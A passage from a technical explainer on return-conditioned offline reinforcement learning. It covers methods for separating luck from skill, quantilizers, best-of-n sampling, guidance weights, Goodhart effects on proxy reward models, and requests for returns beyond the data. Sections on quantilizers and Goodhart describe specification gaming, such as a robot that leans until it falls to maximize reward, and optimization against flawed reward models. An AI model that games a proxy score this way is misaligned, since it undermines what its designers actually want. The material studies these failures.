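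*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards and that it still conditions on a single number. If two very different behaviors have the same average return, the policy may blend them.

Their method conditions on a learned summary of the future, written z. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions, but it must satisfy

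I(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; z | history, action) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. For the gamble, z can record that the agent gambled but not whether the gamble paid. In practice, the training loss includes a penalty for any information about rewards and next states that another network can find in z.

The summary z isn't a return, so an engineer can't just request a high one. Another network learns to predict the average return for each summary. At run time, the program samples many summaries, picks the one with the highest predicted average, and gives it to the policy. If one action has a 1% chance of a return of 100 and otherwise returns 0, while another always returns 10, the predicted averages are 1 and 10, so the program picks the summary for the second action.

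Yang and colleagues proved that this prediction equals the policy's true average return if the constraints hold exactly, the networks fit perfectly and the data reflect the real environment. They also found an error in ESPER's original theory. If a cluster contains the action sequences "left, left" and "right, right", a policy that can't remember its first action will sometimes produce "left, right", which isn't in the cluster. ESPER's revised theory requires a policy with memory.

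A simpler remedy would be to limit how much information z can carry about the future in general. But a strict limit also removes information about the agent's actions, while a loose one still allows z to encode lucky outcomes.

They tested Dichotomy of Control on the example with no right target, using 1,000 samples and several levels of randomness. It came close to the best possible average at every level, while return conditioning and cloning only the successes both chose each action about half the time. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and often slides sideways. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than behavior cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still did reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also generally did better on simulated robots with added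 noise, most clearly on harder ones such as a humanoid.

### Replacing the return with an expectation

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) averages out luck in a more familiar way, by learning values with dynamic programming. It then labels every recorded action with its advantage and trains a transformer to predict actions from the history and the advantage. At run time, another network estimates the highest advantage in the data for the current state, and the transformer uses that estimate to predict the next action.

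In the gambling example, the advantage is +0.4 for the safe action and −0.4 for the gamble, whether the gamble won or lost. In the example with no right target, it is +0.72 for the better action and −0.08 for the worse one. Requesting the highest advantage gives the best policy in both cases.

This works only if the advantage uses an expected result. Gao and colleagues also offer a version that can calculate the advantage as the actual rewards from the rest of the episode minus the state's value. In that version, a lucky gamble would have an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, higher than the safe action's, and the original problem would return. The one-second advantage in π∗0.6 falls between these two approaches.

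Luck can also inflate the value estimates. To favor the best recorded actions, ACT can give more weight to results above its current estimate than to results below it, but this favors lucky results as well as good actions. If a state has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, weighting the higher results nine to one gives the state a value of 0.9 instead of 0.5. An earlier action that leads to this state would look better than it is.

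Gao and colleagues report that, with a suitable method of estimating the advantage, their model clearly outperformed earlier sequence models and roughly matched the best offline value-learning methods on benchmarks that included random environments. However, their approach brings back the need for learned value functions.

### Which settings escape the problem

When a model generates text without outside input and a fixed test judges the answer, the return depends only on the prompt and the model's output, so the problem doesn't arise. Once a user replies, the return can also depend on luck. For example, a sales assistant trained on conversations that ended in a purchase also imitates those in which the customer would have bought anyway. Because a purchase is a pass-or-fail outcome, imitating these conversations makes the improvement smaller but doesn't necessarily reverse it.

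*You Can't Count on Luck* lists conversation, driving and navigating an unknown place as random settings, and says other agents are probably the largest source of randomness in the real world. In its Connect Four game, an opponent's mistakes can mislead a model. If the strong player won every game and the player who used only the right column won one in five, with both playing the same number of games, a sixth of all wins would depend on the opponent making a mistake.

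Rawat found that return conditioning can work well in a simulated market despite its randomness. A shop had 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items to a varying number of customers. The methods learned from 500 episodes of a sensible pricing rule with some random variation. A simple return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible average, compared with 96.8% for behavior cloning, 96.3% for the Decision Transformer and 92.6% for CQL.

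Luck did little harm in this setting, but conditioning on return performed barely better than cloning. Rawat attributes the limited harm to near-optimal data, short episodes and a realistic target return, slightly below the best policy's average. When he made the recorded prices almost entirely random, both return-conditioned methods fell to about 86%, while CQL stayed near 92%.

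## How strongly to condition

Return conditioning did well in Rawat's simulated shop partly because the requested return was realistic. An engineer can condition more strongly by requesting a higher return, cloning a smaller share of the best episodes, or raising the guidance weight. All three move the new policy further from the recorded behavior, and the rarity of the requested outcome limits how far the policy can move.

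### The share of samples that pass

Suppose a fraction q of the samples from a base model meets some condition. Conditioning discards the rest and rescales what is left, so every sample that passes becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new distribution, and the ratio is the same everywhere, so

KL(conditioned, base) = log(1/q).

For q = 1%, this is log 100, or about 4.6.

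The same ratio limits side effects. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to measure. Then

E[c | condition] = Σ base(x) × c(x) / q ≤ E[c] / q,

where the sum runs over the samples that pass. With q = 1%, the expected cost is at most 100 times the base model's. If the base breaks a mug in one attempt out of 5,000, the top 1% of its attempts break one in at most 1 out of 50. That worst case occurs when every breakage is among the selected attempts, perhaps because the fastest attempts are the ones that break mugs.

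These figures describe the selected samples. A text model can reproduce that selection exactly, but a robot can't reproduce the luck that contributed to its successes. In the two-grip example, 20% of attempts succeed, so the distance of the successes from all attempts is log 5 = 1.61. Only 0.38 of this comes from the choice of grip, and the other 1.23 comes from mugs that happened to stay in the gripper.

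Over several steps, luck can also break the formula's limit. Suppose half of all attempts go smoothly and always succeed, and in the other half the mug slips to the edge of the shelf. When it slipped, the old controllers snatched at it 1% of the time, which always saved it, and otherwise let it fall. They therefore snatched in 0.5% of all attempts and succeeded in about half. The formula suggests that conditioning on success should at most double the snatching, to about 1% of attempts. But the arm that conditions on success will snatch every time the mug slips, which is half of all attempts, because the relevant q is the chance of success from the current state, and at the edge of the shelf that is only 1%.

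### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor built the limit on harm into quantilizers, a design for safer agents, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, explains the motive. An agent told only to make money on the stock market might do something that also crashes the market. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution could be the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood.

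Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent can see, and a hidden reward, which it can't. If the hidden reward is never positive and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

E[U among the top q] − k/q.

Suppose the old controllers shelve 2 mugs per tray on average, with an average of 4 on their best 10% of trays and 5 on their best 1%, and that hidden harm averages the equivalent of at most 0.02 mugs per tray. The guaranteed performance is then 1.98 for plain imitation, 3.8 for conditioning on the top 10% and 3.0 for conditioning on the top 1%. Past some point, stronger conditioning increases the worst-case harm more than the visible reward.

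Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee under these assumptions. Carey showed that the result depends on the hidden reward having an upper limit. Without that limit, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms in the demonstrations' average, and selection could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. If the harms are also unlimited, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

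Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reward maximizers in all three games. But only the strictest quantilizer, at q = 1%, clearly beat plain imitation, and only with the hopping robot. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were small networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand episodes, so errors in learning may have hidden the benefit.

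MIRI notes that repeated choices are another weakness. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of three steps can make some sequences of actions 1,000 times as likely as they were under the base distribution.

### Best of n

A simple way to condition a language model is to draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is drawn, so this makes any answer at most n times as likely. Best-of-100 can therefore multiply the model's expected harm by at most 100, the same limit as for a 1% quantilizer.

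Its KL divergence is lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives an upper bound of

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 3.6 for n = 100, compared with 4.6 for the top 1%. The selection is less strict because about 37% of the time, none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%.

A softer version picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the score. As n grows, this approaches the policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty of strength β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, this method's average score falls short of that policy's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where M is at most exp(1/β) − 1. With β = 0.5 and 100 draws, the shortfall is at most 6%. With β = 0.1, M can be as high as about 22,000, so 100 draws may be far too few.

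### Raising the guidance weight

Guidance strengthens a condition without discarding samples. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, introduced CFGRL, which applies classifier-free guidance to actions. With success as the condition, it aims for

π_w(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × P(success | s, a)ʷ.

In the two-grip example, each unit of w multiplies the odds of the handle grip, B, by 6:

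| Guidance weight w | Probability of B | Success rate | KL from the old controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 90% | 55% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 98% | 59% | 1.49 |

Repeated rounds of conditioning produce the same probabilities as guidance when an episode has one decision, but guidance needs only one trained model and no new episodes. With several decisions, the two methods can give very different results. In the earlier example where the handle grip worked only if the arm then carried the mug slowly, four rounds of conditioning raised that grip's probability from 50% to 89%. A guidance weight of 4 would lower it from 50% to 6%, because guidance keeps using the old controllers' success rates, and they usually carried the mug too fast.

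Frans and colleagues proved that every weight w ≥ 0 gives a policy at least as good as π₀. The proof covers any weighting of actions that never decreases as the advantage rises. Such a weighting moves probability towards actions with higher Q-values, so the average Q-value can't fall. But the proof compares each policy only with π₀, so w = 3 could still do worse than w = 1. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

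To test guidance without a value function, they trained goal-conditioned clones on 24 simulated tasks. Ordinary goal conditioning corresponds to w = 1, and they compared it with w = 3. The success rate rose on 17 tasks, stayed the same on four and fell on three. These are some of the results:

| Task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, simple point agent | 4% | 30% |
| Moving one cube, from images | 13% | 37% |
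| Handling several objects, from images | 25% | 40% |
| Maze with teleporters, simple point agent | 46% | 41% |
| Moving two cubes, from images | 10% | 7% |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 0% | 0% |

The losses are small compared with the variation between training runs. In a version where one network picks subgoals and another pursues them, guidance raised success from 23% to 64% in a humanoid maze but lowered it from 75% to 57% in a large point maze.

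On some tasks, success rose and then fell as w increased, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. π∗0.6 uses a stricter advantage threshold instead of a very large w for a similar reason.

Frans and colleagues used a learned value function to label each action good if its advantage was at least zero and bad otherwise. In theory, changing w should then make no difference, because the label's probability is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, and raising either number to the power w leaves it unchanged. Yet changing w still improved performance.

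One likely reason is that the network predicts from partly noised actions. A good action and a bad one can look alike under the noise, so the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is graded, and a larger w pushes the sample further from the boundary between good and bad actions. For π∗0.6, w matters even in theory, because the labels depend partly on what happened in the next second. The same action can be positive in one episode and negative in another, so the probability of a positive label takes values between 0 and 1.

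Changing w needs no retraining, whereas advantage-weighted regression needs a new training run for each setting. Given the same value function, CFGRL succeeded 50% of the time on one robot-arm task, compared with 16% for a diffusion version of advantage-weighted regression. On a large point maze, CFGRL did worse, succeeding 75% of the time compared with 98%. But these results use the best weight for each task, chosen by running the policies, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset can't do.

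### Raising the threshold

Higher thresholds can fail even when the score measures exactly what the engineer wants. In Russo's example from the previous section, a behavior policy picks at random among 100 actions, one reliably good and 99 volatile. Suppose the 99 volatile actions all have the same return distribution, taken from the middle of the range he used, with half of the returns above 0.5 and most near 0 or 1.

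| What counts as success | Share of all attempts that pass | Good action passes | Each other action passes | New probability of the good action | Gain relative to the faithful label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 50% | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Return above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 2.6 |
| Return above 0.95 | 14% | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| Return above 0.99 | 6% | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | −1.0 |

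The good action has a probability of 1% before conditioning. Conditioning with a threshold of 0.8 triples it, but a threshold above about 0.97 makes the policy worse than random choice.

Russo's formula from the previous section expresses the last column as discrimination times alignment. Discrimination, the square root in the formula, compares how sharply the two labels separate the actions, relative to their average pass rates. It is 2.6 at a threshold of 0.8 and still about 1 at 0.99. Alignment, the correlation, is +1 at the lower thresholds, where both labels favor the good action, and −1 at 0.99, where the threshold favors the other 99 actions. In Russo's version, the 99 volatile actions have different distributions, so a threshold also separates them from one another. All 99 have the same average return, so this extra discrimination is useless and lowers the correlation.

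A quantilizer would do much better here because it ranks actions by their expected returns. The good action makes up 1% of the base, so a 1% quantilizer would choose it every time and average a return of 0.9. Cloning the top 1% of episodes selects by actual return instead, and the resulting policy would almost never choose the good action. However, a quantilizer requires estimates of expected returns, which usually means learning a value function.

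### When the score is only a proxy

The score is often wrong. A camera may count a mug as shelved when it is leaning on the edge, and a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, may give a confident answer a higher score than a correct one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and examines how V changes as the engineer conditions on higher and higher values of U.

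How strongly to condition depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first scorer in the table makes errors that are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The second is exactly right 99.9% of the time, but in the other 0.1% a glitch adds an error of at least 1, which exceeds any x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x².

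| Proxy score above | Average true value, bell-shaped errors | Average true value, rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

At moderate thresholds, the scorer with glitches is much better. But a true value above 6 occurs about once in a billion samples, while a glitch that large occurs about once in 36,000. Nearly every sample that scores above 6 therefore does so because of a glitch, and its score is little evidence of its true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay from the same project, describes this pattern, in which true value rises at first and then falls back to where it started.

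Kwa and colleagues proved a general version. The average true value returns to its original level as the threshold t rises if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 and tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

The first condition means that when the sum of two independent errors, X₁ and X₂, is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Such errors are heavy-tailed. The second condition requires very high true values to be much rarer than equally large errors.

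Their other theorem covers light-tailed errors. The average true value rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0.

Bell-shaped errors satisfy this. Errors with an exponential tail narrowly fail it, because the ratio stays at about 0.37.

They call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because with independent errors, conditioning on a high score can fail to raise the average true value but can't reduce it below its level before conditioning.

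### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. One reason, given in a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, is that a persuasive but wrong proposal can fool a judge in ways that an ordinary one can't. The essay's follow-up gives a surprising example. It starts with bell-shaped true values with standard deviation 1 and errors with standard deviation 2, so that stricter selection raises the average true value without limit. Removing the error from every sample whose true value is above 1 or below −1 makes the scorer more accurate, but the highest scores then come almost entirely from samples with large errors and true values below 1. As selection gets stricter, the average true value now approaches 1.

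Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, studied two cases without independence. In the first, true value and error are jointly bell-shaped, with variances a and b and covariance c, and true value varies more than the error. For high thresholds m,

average true value ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and no covariance, each extra point of score corresponds to an expected gain of 0.8 points in true value. A covariance of 1 lowers this gain to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. In all three cases, average true value keeps rising with the score, although the two become almost uncorrelated among the selected samples.

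In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors occur with the lowest true values. True value has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. For one choice of error distribution, selecting scores above 100 reduces the average true value to about 0.0001. Selection therefore gives a worse result than the base, which the theorem rules out when errors are independent.

Selection from a finite number of samples can also be too weak or too strong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes the softer version of best-of-n. When the reward model is imperfect, the paper's bound on true reward is best at a setting between choosing at random and always taking the top-scoring answer. Always taking the top-scoring answer is best when the reward model is perfect.

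### What a distance limit prevents

A limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out extreme scores. Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x², so one sample in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that produces such samples 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, for any average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that score within the limit.

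The chi-squared distance, which appeared in Russo's theorem, is about a million for the same policy. For conditioning on a fraction q of samples, this distance is 1/q − 1. The inequality behind Russo's proof then limits the average error:

increase in average error ≤ √(1/q − 1) × standard deviation of the error.

For q = 1%, the increase is at most about 10 standard deviations, even with a heavy tail, as long as the standard deviation is finite. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses chi-squared distance similarly. The comment adds that the limit is restrictive because the new policy can't do much that the base model almost never does.

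### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to bell-shaped. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also close to bell-shaped, but the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

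Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 but raised the average score by less than 0.03. Policies like the one in the trillion-to-one example therefore weren't available for this model.

The experiment provides good evidence about the two models' scores but weaker evidence about their errors, which it didn't measure separately. Both models are also small by 2026 standards. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Leo Gao and others in which true performance began to fall once optimization had moved a language model too far from its starting point. Under the theorem, that decline shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. So a bell-shaped distribution of scores isn't enough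 to show that an engineer can safely keep raising the threshold.

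## Asking for returns that the data never contained

An engineer can ask a return-conditioned model for a return that no recorded episode earned, whereas stricter thresholds and larger guidance weights strengthen a condition that some recorded episodes met. Suppose a robot arm's old controllers never shelved more than three of the five mugs on a tray. The engineer can still enter a target of five, and the network will output an action.

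### Why training does not settle the answer

If no episode had a return of 5, the reweighting formula gives 0/0, as it does for an untrained agent that has never succeeded. The training loss doesn't determine how a network responds to a target of 5, because it sums prediction errors over recorded steps, and none of those steps has a return-to-go of 5. Two networks can therefore fit the records equally well and respond to that target very differently. Rawat describes such a target as a request to extrapolate, which the training objective does not constrain.

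The model's response to an unseen return therefore depends on details that may matter little within the data, such as how the return enters the network. Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer normalizes the size of the vector that represents the return or, for Atari, passes that vector through a function that flattens out for large inputs, so very large targets all produce nearly the same vector. Emmons and colleagues' simple network uses ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so its predicted action can keep changing as the target rises. The random starting weights and the optimizer matter too, because they determine which of many equally good fits training finds.

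As the target rises past the best recorded return, the achieved return may level off, keep rising or collapse. In some models, the target has no effect. At such high targets, these models look the same as ones whose returns level off, so a fair test also needs low targets, where a model unaffected by the target will still achieve high returns.

### Early signs of extrapolation

Chen and colleagues reported that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could prompt the Decision Transformer with returns above the dataset's maximum, and concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate. For their main Seaquest result, they requested a return of 1,450, about five times the maximum (so the maximum was about 290), and the model scored 1,129.

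However, plain cloning, which receives no target, scored 969. On Qbert, where the requested return was also about five times the maximum in the data, cloning scored 2,464 and the Decision Transformer 2,216. A clone should not average three to five times the best episode it learned from, so the recorded returns and the final scores were probably counted differently. Either way, the target can't explain most of the excess over the best recorded episode.

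*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) contains better evidence that high targets can help. It describes a diffusion model that predicts several future steps for a given target return. On D4RL, the model usually performed best with targets above the highest return in the data, though the agents didn't necessarily achieve those targets.

### Networks that collapse

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the simple network with the Decision Transformer on three datasets for the simulated Walker robot. On the medium-replay data, where most episodes earned little, the simple network's performance dropped quickly once the target return passed a certain point. The simple network held up on the two better datasets, and the Decision Transformer held up on all three.

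Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring unfamiliar targets. It receives the state and the return as separate tokens, so its attention layers can give the return little weight. When they combined the two into one token, performance followed the target closely but fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a very large return might also obscure the state when the two share a token. If they are right, giving the return little weight may explain both why the Decision Transformer stays stable for targets beyond the data and why it often responds weakly to targets within the data.

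They proposed two changes to training. The first, trajectory weighting, sorts the episodes into 20 groups by return and samples each group with

P(group) ∝ f/(f + λ) × exp(−(best return − group's average return)/κ),

where f is the group's share of the episodes, λ is a small constant and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. If those are 100 and 80, the exponential gives a group averaging 60 about 14% of the weight it gives a group averaging 100.

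The other change is a conservative loss, which raises the returns of the top 5% of episodes to at least the dataset's maximum and trains the network to predict the recorded actions. In the mug example, the network would see a three-mug tray labeled as a 4 or 5 and learn to act as the controllers did on that tray. Applying this loss to every episode worked badly on medium-replay data, because the network learned to produce mediocre behavior when given impossible target returns.

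The table gives results for the simple network. The target was the expert's return for Walker, five times the dataset's maximum for the Atari games, and success for AntMaze.

| Task | Original | Weighting only | Conservative loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 73.3 | 54.5 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Qbert | −0.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 19.1 |
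| Seaquest | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| AntMaze, mean of six datasets | 18.3 | 29.2 | 18.2 | 29.5 |

The AntMaze data include successful runs, but few in the harder mazes, so weighting helped and the conservative loss made no difference. On the two Atari games, the original network played no better than chance, and the conservative loss improved it most. Nguyen and colleagues treat both games as extrapolation, but plain cloning did nearly as well on Qbert and better on Seaquest, so the same doubt applies here.

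With the expert's return as the target in every test, the two changes raised the simple network's average across nine D4RL datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. More than 60% of that gain came from two HalfCheetah datasets on which the original network had collapsed. The Decision Transformer had less to gain and rose from 66.7 to 71.9 with a version of the method, but neither model matched CQL.

### Making requests match behavior

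The conservative loss makes an excessive request safer, but it doesn't make the agent achieve the requested return. Yang and Zhang aimed for that with Q-ALIGN DT, the variant described earlier that penalizes the network when a higher request leads to an action with a lower Q-value. They requested returns across D4RL's whole range and measured the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores. Averaged over nine datasets, the gap was 9.0 points for Q-ALIGN DT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer.

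For QT, a transformer trained to prefer actions with high Q-values, the gap was 34.2. QT averaged 89.8 on the benchmark itself, far above the Decision Transformer's 76.2. It chooses high-value actions whatever the target return, so it scores well but matches the target poorly.

The gaps also suggest how each model behaves. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the Decision Transformer scored 42.6 with a gap of 29.2. If the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that always scored 43 would have a gap of about 30, which fits the earlier finding that the target made almost no difference there. Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3 with a gap of 12.4, close to the gap of about 12 that an agent would have if it met every request up to 65 and then leveled off.

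Yang and Zhang also analyzed requests for returns higher than any in the data. The imitation part of the loss then has no examples, so only the penalty remains. The penalty disappears if the chosen action's Q-value is at least as high as that of every recorded action, so the model picks the action with the highest estimated value. Their proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state. With less complete data, the model could choose an action that succeeded once by luck, as the naive Q-learner in the first section did.

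### High return and low cost together

An engineer may also want to limit a cost, such as collisions. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes two targets, the return still to come and the cost still to come. Each target can be common in the data even if the two never occur together. Suppose operators shelved all five mugs on 20% of trays and avoided collisions on 30%, but whenever they shelved all five, they rushed and hit something. The data would then contain no examples of five mugs shelved without a collision.

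Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended Brandfonbrener and colleagues' return-coverage bound to pairs of return and cost targets, with a guarantee that weakens as the pair becomes rarer in the data. They also point out that training treats both targets as numbers to match. If the engineer enters a cost of 20, the model imitates episodes that cost 20, even though the engineer would be happy with less.

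The RCDT model gives more training weight to episodes with high return and low cost. It also learns Q-functions for reward and cost, which push it toward valuable actions and away from costly ones. On 17 SafetyGym tasks, the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost averaged 1.09 times the limit and RCDT's averaged 0.95, with slightly higher returns. Some violations were much larger than these averages. In one task, where a car has to circle within a boundary, the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost was 3.45 times the limit and RCDT's was 2.46 times.

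Bai and colleagues then removed the 40% of episodes with the highest returns. In the tasks below, cost measures how often a robot exceeds a speed limit, and a cost above 1 breaks the constraint. Each cell gives return, then cost.

| Robot | Constrained Decision Transformer, all data | Without the top 40% | RCDT, all data | Without the top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.86, 1.64 | 0.98, 0.08 | 0.86, 0.75 |
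| Hopper | 0.61, 0.22 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.45 | 0.46, 0.74 |
| Walker | 0.79, 0.03 | 0.78, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.01 |

Trained without the best episodes, the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the safety limit on HalfCheetah and lost more than half its return on Hopper. Its results on Walker hardly changed, perhaps because the remaining episodes still included good, safe ones. Some of the worse results may come simply from having less data.

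### How a target leaves the data during an episode

Even a familiar target can become impossible partway through a tray, because the program lowers it only when a reward arrives. Suppose the engineer requests three mugs, the most the old controllers ever managed. If the first three mugs slip, the target is still 3 but only two mugs remain, a combination that no recorded tray contains. If the first three mugs reach the shelf instead, the target falls to 0, and the model imitates controllers that dropped the last two.

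The drift can be faster in the simple network, whose target is the average reward needed per remaining step. Suppose the engineer requests a return of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The best recorded episodes earn 1.1 per step, but the robot earns 0.8. After 500 steps it needs (1,000 − 400)/500 = 1.2 per step, which is already outside the data. After 900 steps it needs 2.8.

Cost targets can also drift outside the range of the data. Once a robot has used up its allowance, any further cost makes the remaining target negative, and no recorded episode has a negative cost.

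The remaining target always matches some recorded episode if the environment is deterministic, the model is exact, and the starting target is in the data. Drift therefore comes from randomness in the environment, prediction errors, or a starting target that was not in the data.

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Doctor that checks the target against the current situation at every step. Pei, Zhang and colleagues call a target feasible if some action that the model can evaluate reliably has a value equal to the target or arbitrarily close to it. Doctor requests several returns near the target and gets a candidate action for each. It then estimates each candidate's Q-value and carries out the action whose estimate is closest to the target. If one candidate's true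 value is within 0.3 of the target and no estimate is off by more than 0.2, the chosen action's true value is within 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 of the target.

When Pei and colleagues reduced the share of high-return episodes in the data, Doctor still matched the requested returns more closely than other return-conditioned models did. But if all the returns near the requested one are also outside the data, training doesn't constrain the predictions that produce the candidates.

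### Choosing a target

The simplest rule is to request the return an expert would get. Chen and colleagues did this for Hopper and Walker but halved the target for HalfCheetah, where the data contained lower returns and the smaller request worked better. Nguyen and colleagues tried several fixed rules with the simple network. Requesting 80% of the dataset's maximum return worked best on Walker's medium data, while requesting the full maximum worked best on the other two Walker datasets. No rule was best in every case, so choosing one again requires trials in the environment.

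The maximum may also come from one lucky episode. A high percentile is less sensitive to this, since at least 10% of episodes reach the 90th percentile. But it is still the same for every starting state, and it can become unreachable like any other fixed target.

A network can instead learn what is achievable from each state. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinformer*, train a transformer to predict the return before the action, with the loss

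|m − 1[g < ĝ]| × (g − ĝ)²,

where ĝ is the prediction, g is the recorded return-to-go, and 1[g < ĝ] equals 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. With m = 0.99, underestimates count 99 times as much as overestimates. If 10% of episodes from some state return 1 and the rest return 0, the ideal prediction is about 0.92, compared with an average of 0.1. As m approaches 1, the prediction approaches the highest recorded return and never exceeds it.

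Zhuang and colleagues describe a maze with a bomb near the start. One recorded path leads from the start through a junction and earns 0. Another begins elsewhere, passes through the same junction and reaches the goal, earning 1. No recorded path from the start earns 1, so a Decision Transformer given that target might walk into the bomb. Reinformer should predict a return of 0 at the start and 1 at the junction. It predicts a new target at every step instead of subtracting rewards from the original one, so an early setback doesn't leave it with a target it can't reach.

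Two weaknesses remain. A prediction of 0.92 lies within the range of the data, but no episode earned exactly that return. With m close to 1, the target can again be a return that an episode earned only by luck.

Chen and colleagues tried a similar idea on a shortest-path problem, with a transformer trained only on random walks. They multiplied its predicted probability for each path length k by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T is the maximum length. With T = 10, this raises the odds of a three-step path over a six-step path by a factor of about 110. The resulting paths were close to optimal. Multi-Game Decision Transformers later reweighted predicted returns in much the same way.

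If new trials are possible, the engineer can raise the target gradually, as upside-down reinforcement learning does. Even when the agent misses a target, the next round of training includes the attempt and its result.

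## Can these models beat the best behavior in their data?

Requesting a return that nobody recorded makes sense only if a model can do better than its data, and "better" can mean several things. Suppose several operators shelve mugs from trays of five. They average 2 mugs per tray, the best operator averages 3, and the best recorded attempt reached 4. One operator has a reliable method for the mugs at the front of the tray and another has one for those at the back, so a model that combined the two methods would shelve all 5. A model might therefore beat the average demonstrator, the best demonstrator or the best recorded trajectory, or even reach the best result possible from combining recorded steps.

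### The average demonstrator

Conditioning on success usually beats the average behavior in the data. Russo's theorem guarantees that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. However, conditioning on a badly chosen return target can still do worse than the average, as in the gambling example.

### The best demonstrator

Beating the best demonstrator is harder. In the two-grip example, suppose one program always gripped from above and one operator always used the handle. A model conditioned on success would succeed 40% of the time, twice the average in the data, but the operator alone succeeds 60% of the time.

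Plain imitation can't beat the best demonstrator either, if all of them face the same situations equally often. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a short proof. A perfect clone of k demonstrators copies each of them 1/k of the time, so

clone's average reward = (1/k) × (sum of the demonstrators' average rewards),

and an average can't exceed its largest term.

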